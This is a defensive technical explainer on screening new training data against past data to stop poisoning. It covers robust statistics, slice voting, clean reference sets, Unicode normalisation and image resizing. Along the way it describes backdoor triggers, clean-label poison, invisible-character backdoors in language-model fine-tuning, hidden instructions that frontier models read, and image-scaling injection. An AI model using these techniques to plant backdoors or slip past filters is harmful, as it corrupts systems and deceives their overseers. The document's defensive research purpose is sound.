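# Screening new training data against past data: normalisation, format checks, sorting and outlier tests as defences against manipulation

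## What screening against past data is meant to stop

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and its owner retrains it regularly because both kinds of mail keep changing. Many of the new examples come from strangers, some of whom want the filter to fail. Data poisoning means adding or altering training records so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One common defence compares new records with earlier data and rejects or holds back those that don't fit. The baseline is the earlier data, or statistics computed from it. The screen is the full set of automatic checks that a record must pass before it is used for training.

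### How outsiders come to supply training data

Many organisations collect training data from sources they do not control, mostly because they lack the time and money to gather and label their own, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research. Some buy or download collections that a third party assembled, and some scrape web pages. In other systems, users supply data as a by-product, as when a click on a "not spam" button becomes a labelled example. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) described at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate.

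Detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks often retrain on recent sensor readings, because the readings drift (change over time) even when nothing is wrong. An attacker who feeds in false readings while this data is being collected can teach the detector to treat a real attack as normal, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. In all the real incidents they list (Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal), the attackers relied on the system continuing to learn after release.

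Suppose an online marketplace retrains a fraud detector every week on 100,000 listings. Each listing has a price, a category, a text, a seller, a date and a label, which is either "fraudulent" or "legitimate". The marketplace checks each week's listings together as a batch. One attacker can submit 1,000 of the 100,000 listings through ordinary seller accounts.

That is 1% of the data, and 1% can be plenty.

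### Three things an attacker may want

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. The setting was much like the marketplace, in that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for instance weekly, on all the mail its users receive. The attack messages contained huge numbers of ordinary words. The filter was trained on them as spam, so it learned to associate ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, accuracy fell so far that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter on. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained a simple classifier on 100 examples to tell two handwritten digits apart, then added just one image that they had optimised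 to do damage. The error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20% in their example runs.

A more selective attacker wants the model to get only chosen cases wrong. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who tries to get a rival's bid sent to the customer's spam folder by sending the customer spam full of the rival's company and product names. In a test with 300 attack messages and a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the target message's words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. On the marketplace, the equivalent is a seller who wants next month's counterfeit watches to pass as legitimate.

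The third aim is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attackers' class. A backdoor might make the fraud detector pass every listing that contains some odd phrase, whoever posts it. Unlike the other two aims, this one also requires the attacker to control some inputs after training, because those inputs must contain the trigger.

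How much a defender must rely on the screen depends heavily on the attacker's aim. Ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals a general loss of accuracy, though only after the model has been damaged. It mostly misses attacks with the other two aims. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAGE* that accuracy figures look normal because a targeted attack may affect a single input and a clean test set does not contain a backdoor's trigger. These attacks are also the hardest to catch beforehand. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that rejects any message whose inclusion makes the filter noticeably worse. It caught every broad attack message but could not tell the targeted ones from ordinary spam, because they harmed the filter's handling of a message that had not yet arrived.

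### What the attacker controls and knows

The usual assumption is that the attacker can add records but cannot edit stored ones. Biggio and colleagues justified this by arguing that outsiders rarely have access to an existing training database but can often contribute to the next version. Contributing can be as easy as opening a user account, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) noted in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*.

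Standard data security is not enough here, because a record that was bad on arrival needs a check on its content. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, recommends cryptographic hashes and digital signatures, which prove that a record has not changed since somebody hashed or signed it. These stop some attacks. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and somebody who buys an expired domain, in some cases for about $60, can swap the pictures at those addresses. A hash check at download catches the swap. But Wikipedia publishes its snapshots at known times, so somebody who edits pages just before a snapshot can get false text into the official copy, and the copy's hash will still match. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

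Whether an attacker can influence the labels depends on how the marketplace assigns them. If it labels listings from buyers' complaints, an attacker with some buyer accounts can influence the labels as well as the content. If its own staff do the labelling, the attacker has to use "clean-label" poison, which is correctly labelled but contains small changes that do the harm.

Attackers' knowledge varies more. White-box attackers know the training data, the model and its settings, black-box attackers know almost nothing, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Defenders generally test against white-box attackers, which is reasonable because an attacker who lacks the real training data can often substitute similar data, and on a marketplace most of the baseline is public. *TraceGuard* (2026), a poison filter for multimodal data, goes further. In its threat model, the attacker acts only through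 the training data but knows the model's architecture, the data sources and all publicly documented defences. A stronger version of the attacker also knows the filter itself completely. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass.

Experiments often let the attacker control a few per cent of the data; Koh and colleagues allowed at most 3%. A percentage may be the wrong unit for some models, though. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

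### Why removing what differs should remove the poison

Koh and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this defence from the attacker's side. Poison that closely resembles clean data should affect the model in roughly the same way as clean data, so it should do little harm. An attacker who wants to change the model therefore has to submit records that differ from clean ones. Discarding the records that differ too much should remove the harmful ones. Researchers call this defence data sanitisation.

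To apply the argument, the defender needs a measure of difference. An anomaly score $s(x)$ is a number saying how unlike the baseline a record $x$ is, and the defender flags every record whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$. The records that would get through form the accepted region:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{x : s(x) < \tau\}$$

The screen's other checks, such as those on format, shrink the accepted region further. If the score were the distance between a listing's price and the average past price in its category, that region would be a band of prices around each average.

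Screening works well against attackers who ignore it. In the broad attack on SpamBayes, when attack emails made up only 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training set combined. Any comparison of message length with past mail would have exposed the attack. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the sanitisation defences.

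The argument can fail in two ways. The first is that poison need not look different. The screen measures difference with a score, and the model may learn from features that the score ignores. The screen also tends to judge records one at a time, while the model learns from all of them, so many unremarkable records can together have a large effect. Koh and colleagues exploited this by optimising poison to pass several common outlier tests. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that a defender cannot filter out even when told exactly how the attacker placed it. It survived eleven defences that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. Human inspection is also unreliable. Han and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86%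 of the poison that altered content while keeping labels intact.

Screening can also fail if the past data is itself poisoned. Zeng and colleagues also tested five defences that compare new data with a reference set assumed to be clean, and their performance collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of the defences worse than guessing. This is a particular problem for a system that retrains every week, because any poisoned data that gets through one week will normally be part of the past data used for screening the next.

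A screen mainly limits attackers to data it will accept, rather than keeping them out entirely. The harm they can do with that data is a better measure of the screen than the number of known attacks it stops.

### The steps of a screen, and how to count its mistakes

With a baseline in hand, the checks run in roughly this order:

1. Normalise the records, which means rewriting them into one standard form so that equal content looks equal. "$1,200.00" and "1200 USD" become the same price.
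2. Check each record against a schema, a written description of which fields a record has and which types and values they may take. A listing with a negative price or no seller fails here.
3. Sort the records and remove duplicates and near-duplicates, so that a listing does not count 300 times because somebody submitted it 300 times.
4. Give each remaining record an anomaly score and flag those that reach the threshold.
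5. Compare the batch as a whole with past batches. A thousand listings can each look ordinary while the share of cheap phones from new accounts triples.
6. Deal with the flagged records: discard them, hold them back, or send them to a person.

The order of the steps matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. A search for exact duplicates will miss copies that differ by one space if it runs before normalisation, and an attacker can shift an average more easily if the duplicates are still in the data. NSA and its partners advise sanitising the data before every training or fine-tuning run, since a check at first collection doesn't cover data added later.

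A screen is judged by its detection rate, the share of poisoned records it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean records it flags. Either rate can be made perfect by flagging everything or nothing, so a claim about one means little without the other. Han and colleagues found that one defence suppressed backdoors well but discarded so much data that the model trained on the remainder was right less than half the time. Their own method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of targeted attacks while discarding under 2% of the training data. It used a few examples already confirmed as poison, which most defenders do not have.

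Even a low false-positive rate can flag more clean records than poisoned ones, because clean records are so much more common. Suppose the marketplace's screen has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It flags 900 of the attacker's 1,000 listings and 1,980 of the 99,000 others, so more than two thirds of the flagged listings are clean. In a week with no attack, it flags about 2,000 listings, all of them clean. A fixed rule such as "discard the most unusual 5%" is worse, because even if it caught all 1,000 poisoned listings, it would also throw out 4,000 good ones every week. The 90% screen still lets 100 poisoned listings through to the detector, and these also join the baseline unless somebody finds them later.

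## Choosing the past data to compare with, and keeping it clean

Before it can score a listing, the marketplace has to decide which old listings count as normal. It could have staff verify a few hundred by hand and compare everything with those. It could keep using a fixed snapshot, such as everything from last spring. Or it could use all recent data, such as the last ten weeks of accepted listings, and drop the oldest week whenever it adds a new one.

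A rolling baseline of recent data follows drift without extra work. Ciocarlie (2010), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors*, tested this on software that learns what normal traffic to a web server looks like and raises an alert on anything else. One version was trained once, while the other kept rebuilding itself from roughly the last 75 hours of traffic. Over 500 hours, the two performed similarly. On traffic collected from the same site months later, both raised more alerts at first. The rolling version's alert rate then fell back below 1%, but the fixed version's stayed at about 7%. At that rate, the marketplace would flag 7,000 listings in a week with no attack.

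A frozen snapshot is useful because an attacker who started in June cannot have touched data from April. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) also includes arrival times in its model of the attacker, because many defences assume a limit on the number of poisoned records, and an attacker who posts to the open web can always post more. But a snapshot only helps if it predates the attack, and it goes stale. A rolling baseline stays current, but a patient attacker can shift it a little each week, and Ciocarlie concedes that the traffic alone is not enough to distinguish this from legitimate change.

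A hand-verified set is the most trustworthy in principle, but it takes the most work per record. Han and colleagues list some defences that need 100 verified images, others that need 1,000, and one that by default needs 10,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.

A small set can work very well if it is clean. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 verified images per class. It represents each image by a neural network's internal features, then subtracts from each new image the closest blend of verified images from the same class. A large remainder is weak evidence of manipulation by itself, because 30 images cannot cover everything a class might contain. *SCR* therefore looks for classes in which many remainders point in the same direction, as a shared trigger would cause, and flags the images that lie far along that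 direction. On each of three image datasets, the detection rate averaged across the backdoor attacks was above 99.5%, with under 2% false positives.

### How poison in the baseline hides later poison

Suppose past prices in one category cluster around 100 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10, and the screen flags any price more than three deviations from the mean. It accepts prices from 70 to 130. Now suppose an attacker has got listings priced at 1,000 into the baseline, perhaps before anybody was running the check, and they make up 3% of it. The mean becomes

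$$0.97 \times 100 + 0.03 \times 1000 = 127$$

and the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{0.97 \times 10^2 + 0.97 \times 0.03 \times 900^2} \approx 154.$$

The upper limit is now almost 590. A price of 500 used to be 40 standard deviations from the mean and is now 2.4 away, so it passes.

The planted prices themselves still fail the test, at 5.7 standard deviations from the mean, so the marketplace could remove them by running the test on its own baseline. That stops working once they make up 10% of the data, because they then lie just under three standard deviations from the mean. Raising the planted prices further doesn't push them past three, because the standard deviation grows too.

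Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) call this masking in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*. Their example has five measurements of one length, with a misplaced decimal point in the fourth: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 63.1 and 6.28. The bad value lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, inside the usual limit of 2.5.

The remedy is to use statistics that a minority of bad values cannot move far. The median, or middle value, replaces the mean. The median absolute deviation (MAD) replaces the standard deviation:

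$$\text{MAD} = 1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}_i \left| x_i - \operatorname{median}_j (x_j) \right|$$

The MAD is the typical distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it agrees with the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The slipped decimal scores 1,277.5 when measured with the median and the MAD. In the price example, if the genuine prices follow a bell curve, the median moves from 100 to about 100.4 and the MAD from 10 to about 10.4, so a price of 500 scores nearly 39.

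Rousseeuw and Hubert compare such statistics by their breakdown value, the smallest share of the data that somebody must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. One record is enough to do this to the mean or the standard deviation, so their breakdown value in a large dataset is effectively 0%, while for the median and the MAD it is about 50%. The median is a noisier estimate than the mean on clean bell-shaped data, but the difference hardly matters with thousands of listings per category.

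However, the 50% applies to whatever group of records the statistic is calculated from. The marketplace's attacker has only 1% of all listings, but could put all 1,000 of them in a category with 900 genuine ones, which would give the attacker a majority there and the ability to set the median.

Masking also affects checks on several features at once. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot brain weight against body weight for 28 animal species, three of them dinosaurs with large bodies and small brains. The dinosaurs stretch the ordinary ellipse of normal values so much that they end up near its edge. A robust alternative, the minimum covariance determinant, measures distances from the subset of records (three quarters of them, say) that forms the tightest cloud, which exposes the dinosaurs. It works best with more than five times as many records as features, and beyond about 20 features other methods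 are needed. The text of a listing and the content of a network packet both have far more features than that.

### Letting slices of the past vote

*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) presents a way to clean a baseline without reducing it to a few robust statistics. (Cretu is the same researcher as Ciocarlie.) The method is for software that learns what normal network traffic looks like from past packets, some of which are unlabelled attacks. It assumes that a particular attack usually comes in a burst, so over a long enough period it will appear in only a few short stretches.

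They cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a separate small model on each, which gave 100 models. A burst of attack packets corrupts the models whose slices it falls in and leaves the rest alone. They then ran every packet from the next 100 hours through all the models. Model $i$ gives packet $P_j$ a label $L_{j,i}$, which is 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal, and the packet's score is the weighted share of models that label it abnormal:

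$$\text{SCORE}(P_j) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_{j,i}, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

The weights $w_i$ are either all equal or equal to the number of packets each model learned from, and the second option worked slightly better. Packets that score at or below a voting threshold $V$ go into the training data for the final model, and the rest go into a separate model of abnormal traffic.

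To see how high $V$ can be, suppose an attack has corrupted a share $N_p$ of the models. Those models label its packets normal. If all the others label them abnormal, the score is $1 - N_p$, and the packets are out only if this exceeds $V$. With equal weights, the condition is therefore

$$1 - V > N_p.$$

With $V = 0.35$, the vote still rejects an attack that is present in fewer than 65% of the slices. A lower $V$ tolerates more corrupted slices but throws out more traffic that is legitimate but rare. Shorter slices confine an attack to fewer models but leave each model with less training data, and three-hour slices worked best here.

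Cretu and colleagues tried the method with two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both learn from short runs of bytes inside packets. The full dataset was about 500 hours of real traffic to three hosts, and they kept the last 100 hours for testing.

| Detector and host | Detection rate, unfiltered baseline | Detection rate, after voting | False-positive rate, unfiltered | False-positive rate, after voting |
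|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Anagram had missed every attack because its training data contained the same attacks, so it had learned them as normal. Payl improved less, partly because some attacks have byte frequencies much like those of the site's ordinary traffic, and cleaning the training data doesn't change that.

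The 100% detection rate on www1 covers only 99 attack packets, from a handful of attacks on forum software. The false-positive rate of 0.10% comes to roughly 775 false alarms over 775,000 test packets. Cretu and colleagues also chose the $V$ that gave the best detection, which a defender without labelled attacks cannot do.

Ciocarlie later removed that last advantage by setting both parameters from the unlabelled traffic. A slice ends once new content is appearing only slowly, which took about two hours and 20 minutes on average. To set $V$, the method considers only packets that at least one model flagged. It chooses the $V$ that maximises the share of these packets kept minus $V$, which favours a low threshold that still keeps most of them. With these settings, detection was 92.9% on www1 and still 100% on lists, with false-positive rates of 0.16% and 0.10%.

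The marketplace could do the same with one model per week for the past year. In theory, with $V = 0.35$, a campaign could run for 33 of the 52 weeks and still lose the vote.

### When the attack is in every slice

Cretu and colleagues then defeated their own method by putting one attack packet into every slice and into the data that the models vote on. With $V = 0.35$, detection fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists. The false-positive rates stayed the same or fell slightly, so a defender watching the number of alerts would have noticed nothing wrong.

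A persistent attacker succeeds only if the planted content repeats. In another test, 20 pieces of attack code were planted in each slice and 100 more in the data to be voted on, all produced with a tool that makes every copy look different. All the models still labelled the 100 as abnormal, because on average 82% of the byte sequences in each piece were new.

They handle repeated attacks by having each site share its model of abnormal traffic, built from the packets voted abnormal. Models of normal traffic are too specific to one site to be worth sharing, but an attack looks much the same everywhere. They assume that an attacker cannot saturate every site's data at the same time, so at least one site's data will contain the attack only as a short burst, which the vote will remove. The other sites can then either delete from their own normal model everything that also appears in the shared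 abnormal one, or drop the training packets that match the shared model and retrain.

In the test, each attack in turn poisoned one of the three hosts while the other two stayed clean. Average detection on the poisoned hosts was between 45% and 52%, and sharing raised it to 100%, whether by deleting or retraining. Deleting took under half a minute but more than doubled the false-positive rate on www1 and www, because some content that is abnormal on one site is ordinary on another. Retraining took between 11 and 33 minutes and did not raise the false-positive rate.

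Whether the assumption holds depends on how hard it is to attack several sites. Cretu and colleagues thought that attacking many networks would take considerable resources. The assumption looks weaker for marketplaces, since somebody who opens 50 seller accounts on one can probably open 50 on another. A dishonest partner could also submit a model that marks a competitor's legitimate content as abnormal, a problem Cretu and colleagues left for later work.

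Ciocarlie suggests a local alternative: sending a random sample of the training data to a slower, more reliable check. This can catch persistent attacks because they are always present in the data. If 1% of listings are poisoned, a random sample of 300 contains at least one poisoned listing 95% of the time, though somebody still has to recognise it.

### How clean a reference set has to be

The obvious alternative is to compare new data with a reference set that people have checked, rather than with unverified past data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) showed experimentally that this set has to be very clean, though how clean depends on the defence. Only the first of the five defences in the experiment flags individual records, but all five depend on a reference set in the same way.

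| Defence and its job | Poison in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: flag poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% caught | 3.1% caught |
| MNTD: tell backdoored models from clean ones | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.628 |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor from a model | 8 of 1,000 | attack works 12.6% of the time | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor from a model | 30 of 1,000 | attack works 18.8% of the time | 62.7% |
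| MW-Net: train well despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

(AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Strictly, the headline figure of less than 1% poison applies only to I-BAU. The figure was exactly 1% for two of the others and 3% for Neural Cleanse. MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy with a fifth of its set mislabelled, but still did much better than no defence. The general point still holds, because the defence that fared worst is the only one listed that screens data.

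The overall percentage of poisoned data can also be misleading. *GARD* (2026) describes a defence that repairs models trained on pairs of images and text, using 20,000 clean images, 20 for each of 1,000 classes. Adding one poisoned image to the attacker's target class raised the attack's success rate from 0.8% to 19%, and adding two raised it to 69%. One image is only 0.005% of the whole set but nearly 5% of that class. The attack probably recovers because the defence retrains the model on these images, so a trigger paired with the attacker's label reinforces the link that the retraining is supposed to break.

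Not every method is this fragile. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a detector whose AUC fell only from 0.984 to 0.979 when 1% of its trusted set carried the attacker's trigger, and to 0.931 at 5%. At 1%, poison with a different trigger had no effect. This shows that collapse is avoidable, but the test covered only one attack on one dataset, so it doesn't show that collapse is rare.

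Checking data by hand does not guarantee that it is pure enough. In Zeng and colleagues' inspection experiment, 10% of the images were poisoned. When the poisoned images had altered content and wrong labels, the professionals missed about 11% of them and rejected 9% of the clean images, so the images they accepted would still be about 1.3% poison. When the poisoned images had correct labels, the professionals missed so many that the accepted set would still be about 9.5% poison. A set drawn from cleaner data would start with less poison, but inspection would add little protection against this type.

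Zeng and colleagues propose picking the reference set automatically. Their method, Meta-Sift, searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained on clean records should do well on other clean records and badly on poisoned ones, so the poison should end up in the second part. In tests on CIFAR-10 with twelve different attacks, Meta-Sift picked 1,000 images each time, none of them poisoned. With such a set, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of the poison from a simple patch attack, compared with 89.3% with a fully clean set and 44.9% with a random sample of the contaminated data.

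The method needs poison to be a minority within each class, and it becomes less reliable when used to select more than about 5% of the data. Two attacks that Zeng and colleagues designed against it failed. But it is much better at finding some clean records than at finding the poisoned ones. When Han and colleagues used it as a filter and discarded the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, they removed at most about 105 of 500 poisoned images on average.

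### Keeping the confirmed poison as well

Anyone who inspects records closely enough to certify some as clean will probably also confirm a few as poisoned, but most defences ignore the poisoned ones. Han and colleagues argue that this is a waste, because a defender with only a clean set knows what normal data looks like and has to suspect everything else, whereas confirmed poison shows where the attack is.

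Their method, SAGE, needs just 22 verified images on CIFAR-10, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A neural network trained beforehand on a different dataset turns each image into a list of features. For a new image $i$, SAGE then computes

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{k\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{k\,\text{sim}(i,j)}},$$

where $j$ runs over the verified images, $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and $\text{sim}(i,j)$ measures how similar the two images' features are. The constant $k$ sets how far the most similar images dominate. The result is an estimated probability of poison, and SAGE removes the image if it reaches 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09, so an image has to be clearly closer to the confirmed poison than to the clean examples.

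Han and colleagues tested SAGE on poisoned data with correct labels. Without a defence, two of the three targeted attacks succeeded in 75–100% of trials, and SAGE cut this to 5% or less. It was less effective against backdoors, where four attacks that had succeeded about 90% of the time or more still succeeded 13–46% of the time. On a larger dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

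Between a third and a half of the CIFAR-10 images that SAGE removed were clean. That is tolerable because SAGE removed so few images, but this result depends on having clean examples from every class. When the clean examples were picked at random instead, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images rather than about 200. For the marketplace, this suggests spending the verification budget on a few listings from every category before adding more from the popular ones.

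SAGE cannot help against a new kind of attack until somebody has found two examples of it. It also relies on the remaining poison resembling those examples. An attacker could make the poisoned records less alike, though each one would probably work less well. Han and colleagues did not test this, or what happens if one of the 20 "clean" images is poisoned.

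## Putting records into one standard form

The later checks all compare new data with past data, such as a new title with old titles, a price with past prices, or a photo with earlier photos. Software compares stored values, so an attacker can make it treat identical items as different, for instance by putting an invisible character in a different place in each copy of a listing. Two words or pictures can also look identical to the person who labels them but give the model different data.

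Normalisation runs before the other checks to remove these disguises. It cannot detect false content, so a listing for a counterfeit watch with a plain title and a correctly formatted price passes through unchanged.

### What each step does to text

Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character. Some characters can be stored in more than one valid way. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by an accent character. The two look the same, but a simple search for one misses the other.

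The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines standard ways to remove such differences. NFC, the mildest of the common forms, merges only spellings that should always look and behave the same. It splits each character into its parts, puts any accents in a fixed order and recombines what it can. NFKC also replaces variants that may look different, such as full-width letters, circled digits, superscripts and the joined "fi" that some fonts use.

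The character variants that NFKC replaces sometimes carry meaning. Sellers often write cents as superscripts, and NFKC turns "$12⁹⁹" into "$1299". It also turns "1½ litres" into "11⁄2 litres". The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". A sensible compromise is to train on NFC text and keep a separate NFKC copy for comparisons.

Neither form removes zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, or direction controls. Direction controls let writers mix English with Arabic or Hebrew, but they can also make a stored "4321" appear as "1234". The pipeline has to handle the two kinds separately. Deleting zero-width characters is usually enough. But deleting a direction control leaves "4321" in the training data when the labeller saw "1234", so it is safer to rewrite the text in the order it appears or hold the record back.

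NFKC does not merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) provides a table of look-alikes and a procedure that reduces any string to a "skeleton". The procedure puts the characters in display order, separates accents from letters, deletes invisible characters and replaces each remaining character with a standard character for its shape. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match, as they do for "paypal" in Latin letters and "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а".

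Skeletons are only for comparing text, because making one turns the digit 1 into the letter "l", which would corrupt any price containing a 1. The blogger paultendo points out, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, that the look-alike table and NFKC map 31 characters differently. For instance, NFKC turns the long "ſ" into "s", while the table matches it with "f", so the order of the steps can change the result.

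A simpler check looks for words that mix alphabets. It catches the fake "paypal" but misses "ѕсоре", which looks like the English word "scope" but is entirely Cyrillic. Flagging every word that has a possible look-alike in another alphabet would catch that too, but it would also flag a lot of legitimate text because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look the same. The marketplace would probably do better to compare skeletons with a list of brand names that counterfeiters often imitate.

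Suppose a seller submits a title that looks like "NEW rosé gold watch". It has full-width letters in "NEW", a separate accent in "rosé", a zero-width space inside "gold" and a Cyrillic "а" in "watch".

| Step | What changes | Characters in the title |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | Nothing yet | 21 |
| NFC | "e" and its accent become "é" | 20 |
| NFKC | "ＮＥＷ" becomes "NEW" | 20 |
| Removing invisible characters | The zero-width space disappears from "gold" | 19 |
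| Comparing skeletons | The Cyrillic "а" matches the Latin "a" | 19 |

These steps allow a search for "gold" or "watch" to find the title, and the duplicate search to match it with any plain copy.

### Hidden characters as triggers

Spammers used hidden characters against filters before researchers studied them systematically. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of hidden change on eight language systems, three of them commercial. The changes were invisible characters, look-alike characters, text-direction controls, and letters followed by a backspace that erases them on screen. A single change could significantly reduce a system's performance, and three were enough to break most of the systems. In one example, a detector's toxicity score for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the text looked the same. Invisible characters had no effect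 on some models, perhaps because the software that splits text into units for the model discarded them.

These experiments attacked trained models, but the same characters can also be used to poison training data. *BadNL* (2020), an early study of backdoors in language models, included zero-width and control characters among its possible triggers.

A tool for protecting authors provides more recent evidence that models learn from hidden characters. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) set out to let authors prove that somebody had trained a model on their documents. They added two invisible sequences to each document, a cue and a reply. A model trained on the documents should produce the reply when it receives the cue. A backdoor works the same way, though the response here is harmless.

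They marked 40 documents in a fine-tuning set of 1,000. The models produced the reply in 28% to 88% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of text. In more than 100,000 attempts with cues that were in none of the documents, the models never produced the matching reply. Adding more unmarked documents did not steadily weaken the effect, even when the marked ones made up only 0.25% of the data. The number of marked records seems to matter more than their share, as with the 250 documents that were enough to backdoor much larger models.

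Ordinary data cleaning offers little protection. Li and colleagues rebuilt six published pipelines for cleaning language-model data and ran 130 invisible characters through them. Five of the six, including those for the widely used C4 and FineWeb datasets, removed none. The sixth, for the Pile, removed seven. Some pipelines might still drop a document containing them because it gets a low quality score, but this can't be relied on as a defence. All 130 characters also survived posting on Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and LinkedIn, though only 20 survived conversion to PDF.

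Changing all letters to lower case left every mark intact, and replacing half the words with synonyms left 99.9% of them. Paraphrasing the text with another model or translating it into another language and back removed them all, but both methods take a lot of computation and change the wording. Deleting the invisible characters also works and takes almost no computation.

The deletion list should cover every kind of invisible character that the text does not need. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether five frontier models would follow instructions hidden in invisible characters, and found that OpenAI's models were better at reading one encoding and Anthropic's at another. A filter built around one model could therefore miss hidden instructions that another model can read.

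Boucher and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no list. They turned each text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software, so that the model received roughly what a person would see. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, direction controls or backspaces, and most attacks that used look-alikes. It also lowered the translation system's quality score on clean text by 6.2%, because the recognition software sometimes misread ordinary letters. Better recognition software would reduce this loss, but few pipelines need this defence, because deletion and skeletons stop most of the same attacks.

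### Images that change when resized

Saving the same photo at two quality settings produces two quite different files. To compare photos, a pipeline has to decode each file into a grid of pixels and resize the grid to the model's fixed input size. It may then re-encode the result, often as a JPEG, which saves space by discarding fine detail.

Resizing a photo can reveal a hidden picture, because some resizing methods use only a small share of the original pixels. Shrinking a photo from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 by keeping one pixel from each block of 100 uses 1% of them. An attacker who alters those pixels can make the small picture completely different while the large one looks almost untouched. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, gives the example of a photo of a sheep that becomes a photo of a wolf when resized.

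Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used image scaling to hide poisoned training data. Many backdoor triggers are visible, so a person checking the training images might notice them. If the trigger appears only after resizing, that person sees a clean image with the right label. The hidden backdoors worked as well as unhidden ones, and the detectors available at the time were not good enough to expose them. *Decamouflage* (2020) describes the same problem in a face-recognition system, where the poisoned image looks like an administrator's face and is labelled as one, so the person collecting the data has no reason to reject it.

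The obvious remedy is to resize images before anybody labels or checks them, and to train on the same small images. A resizing method that averages all the pixels in each block also helps, because the attacker then has to change much more of the original to control the result. The underlying problem persists. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) describes images whose hidden instructions depend on the scale at which a model receives them, although the attack targets models in use rather than their training data.

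### Whether compression removes poison

Another kind of image poison is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so it might discard the pattern too. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale against 12 methods that alter images so that models trained on them perform badly. The two steps restored much of the lost accuracy, and poison adapted to them was not very effective either.

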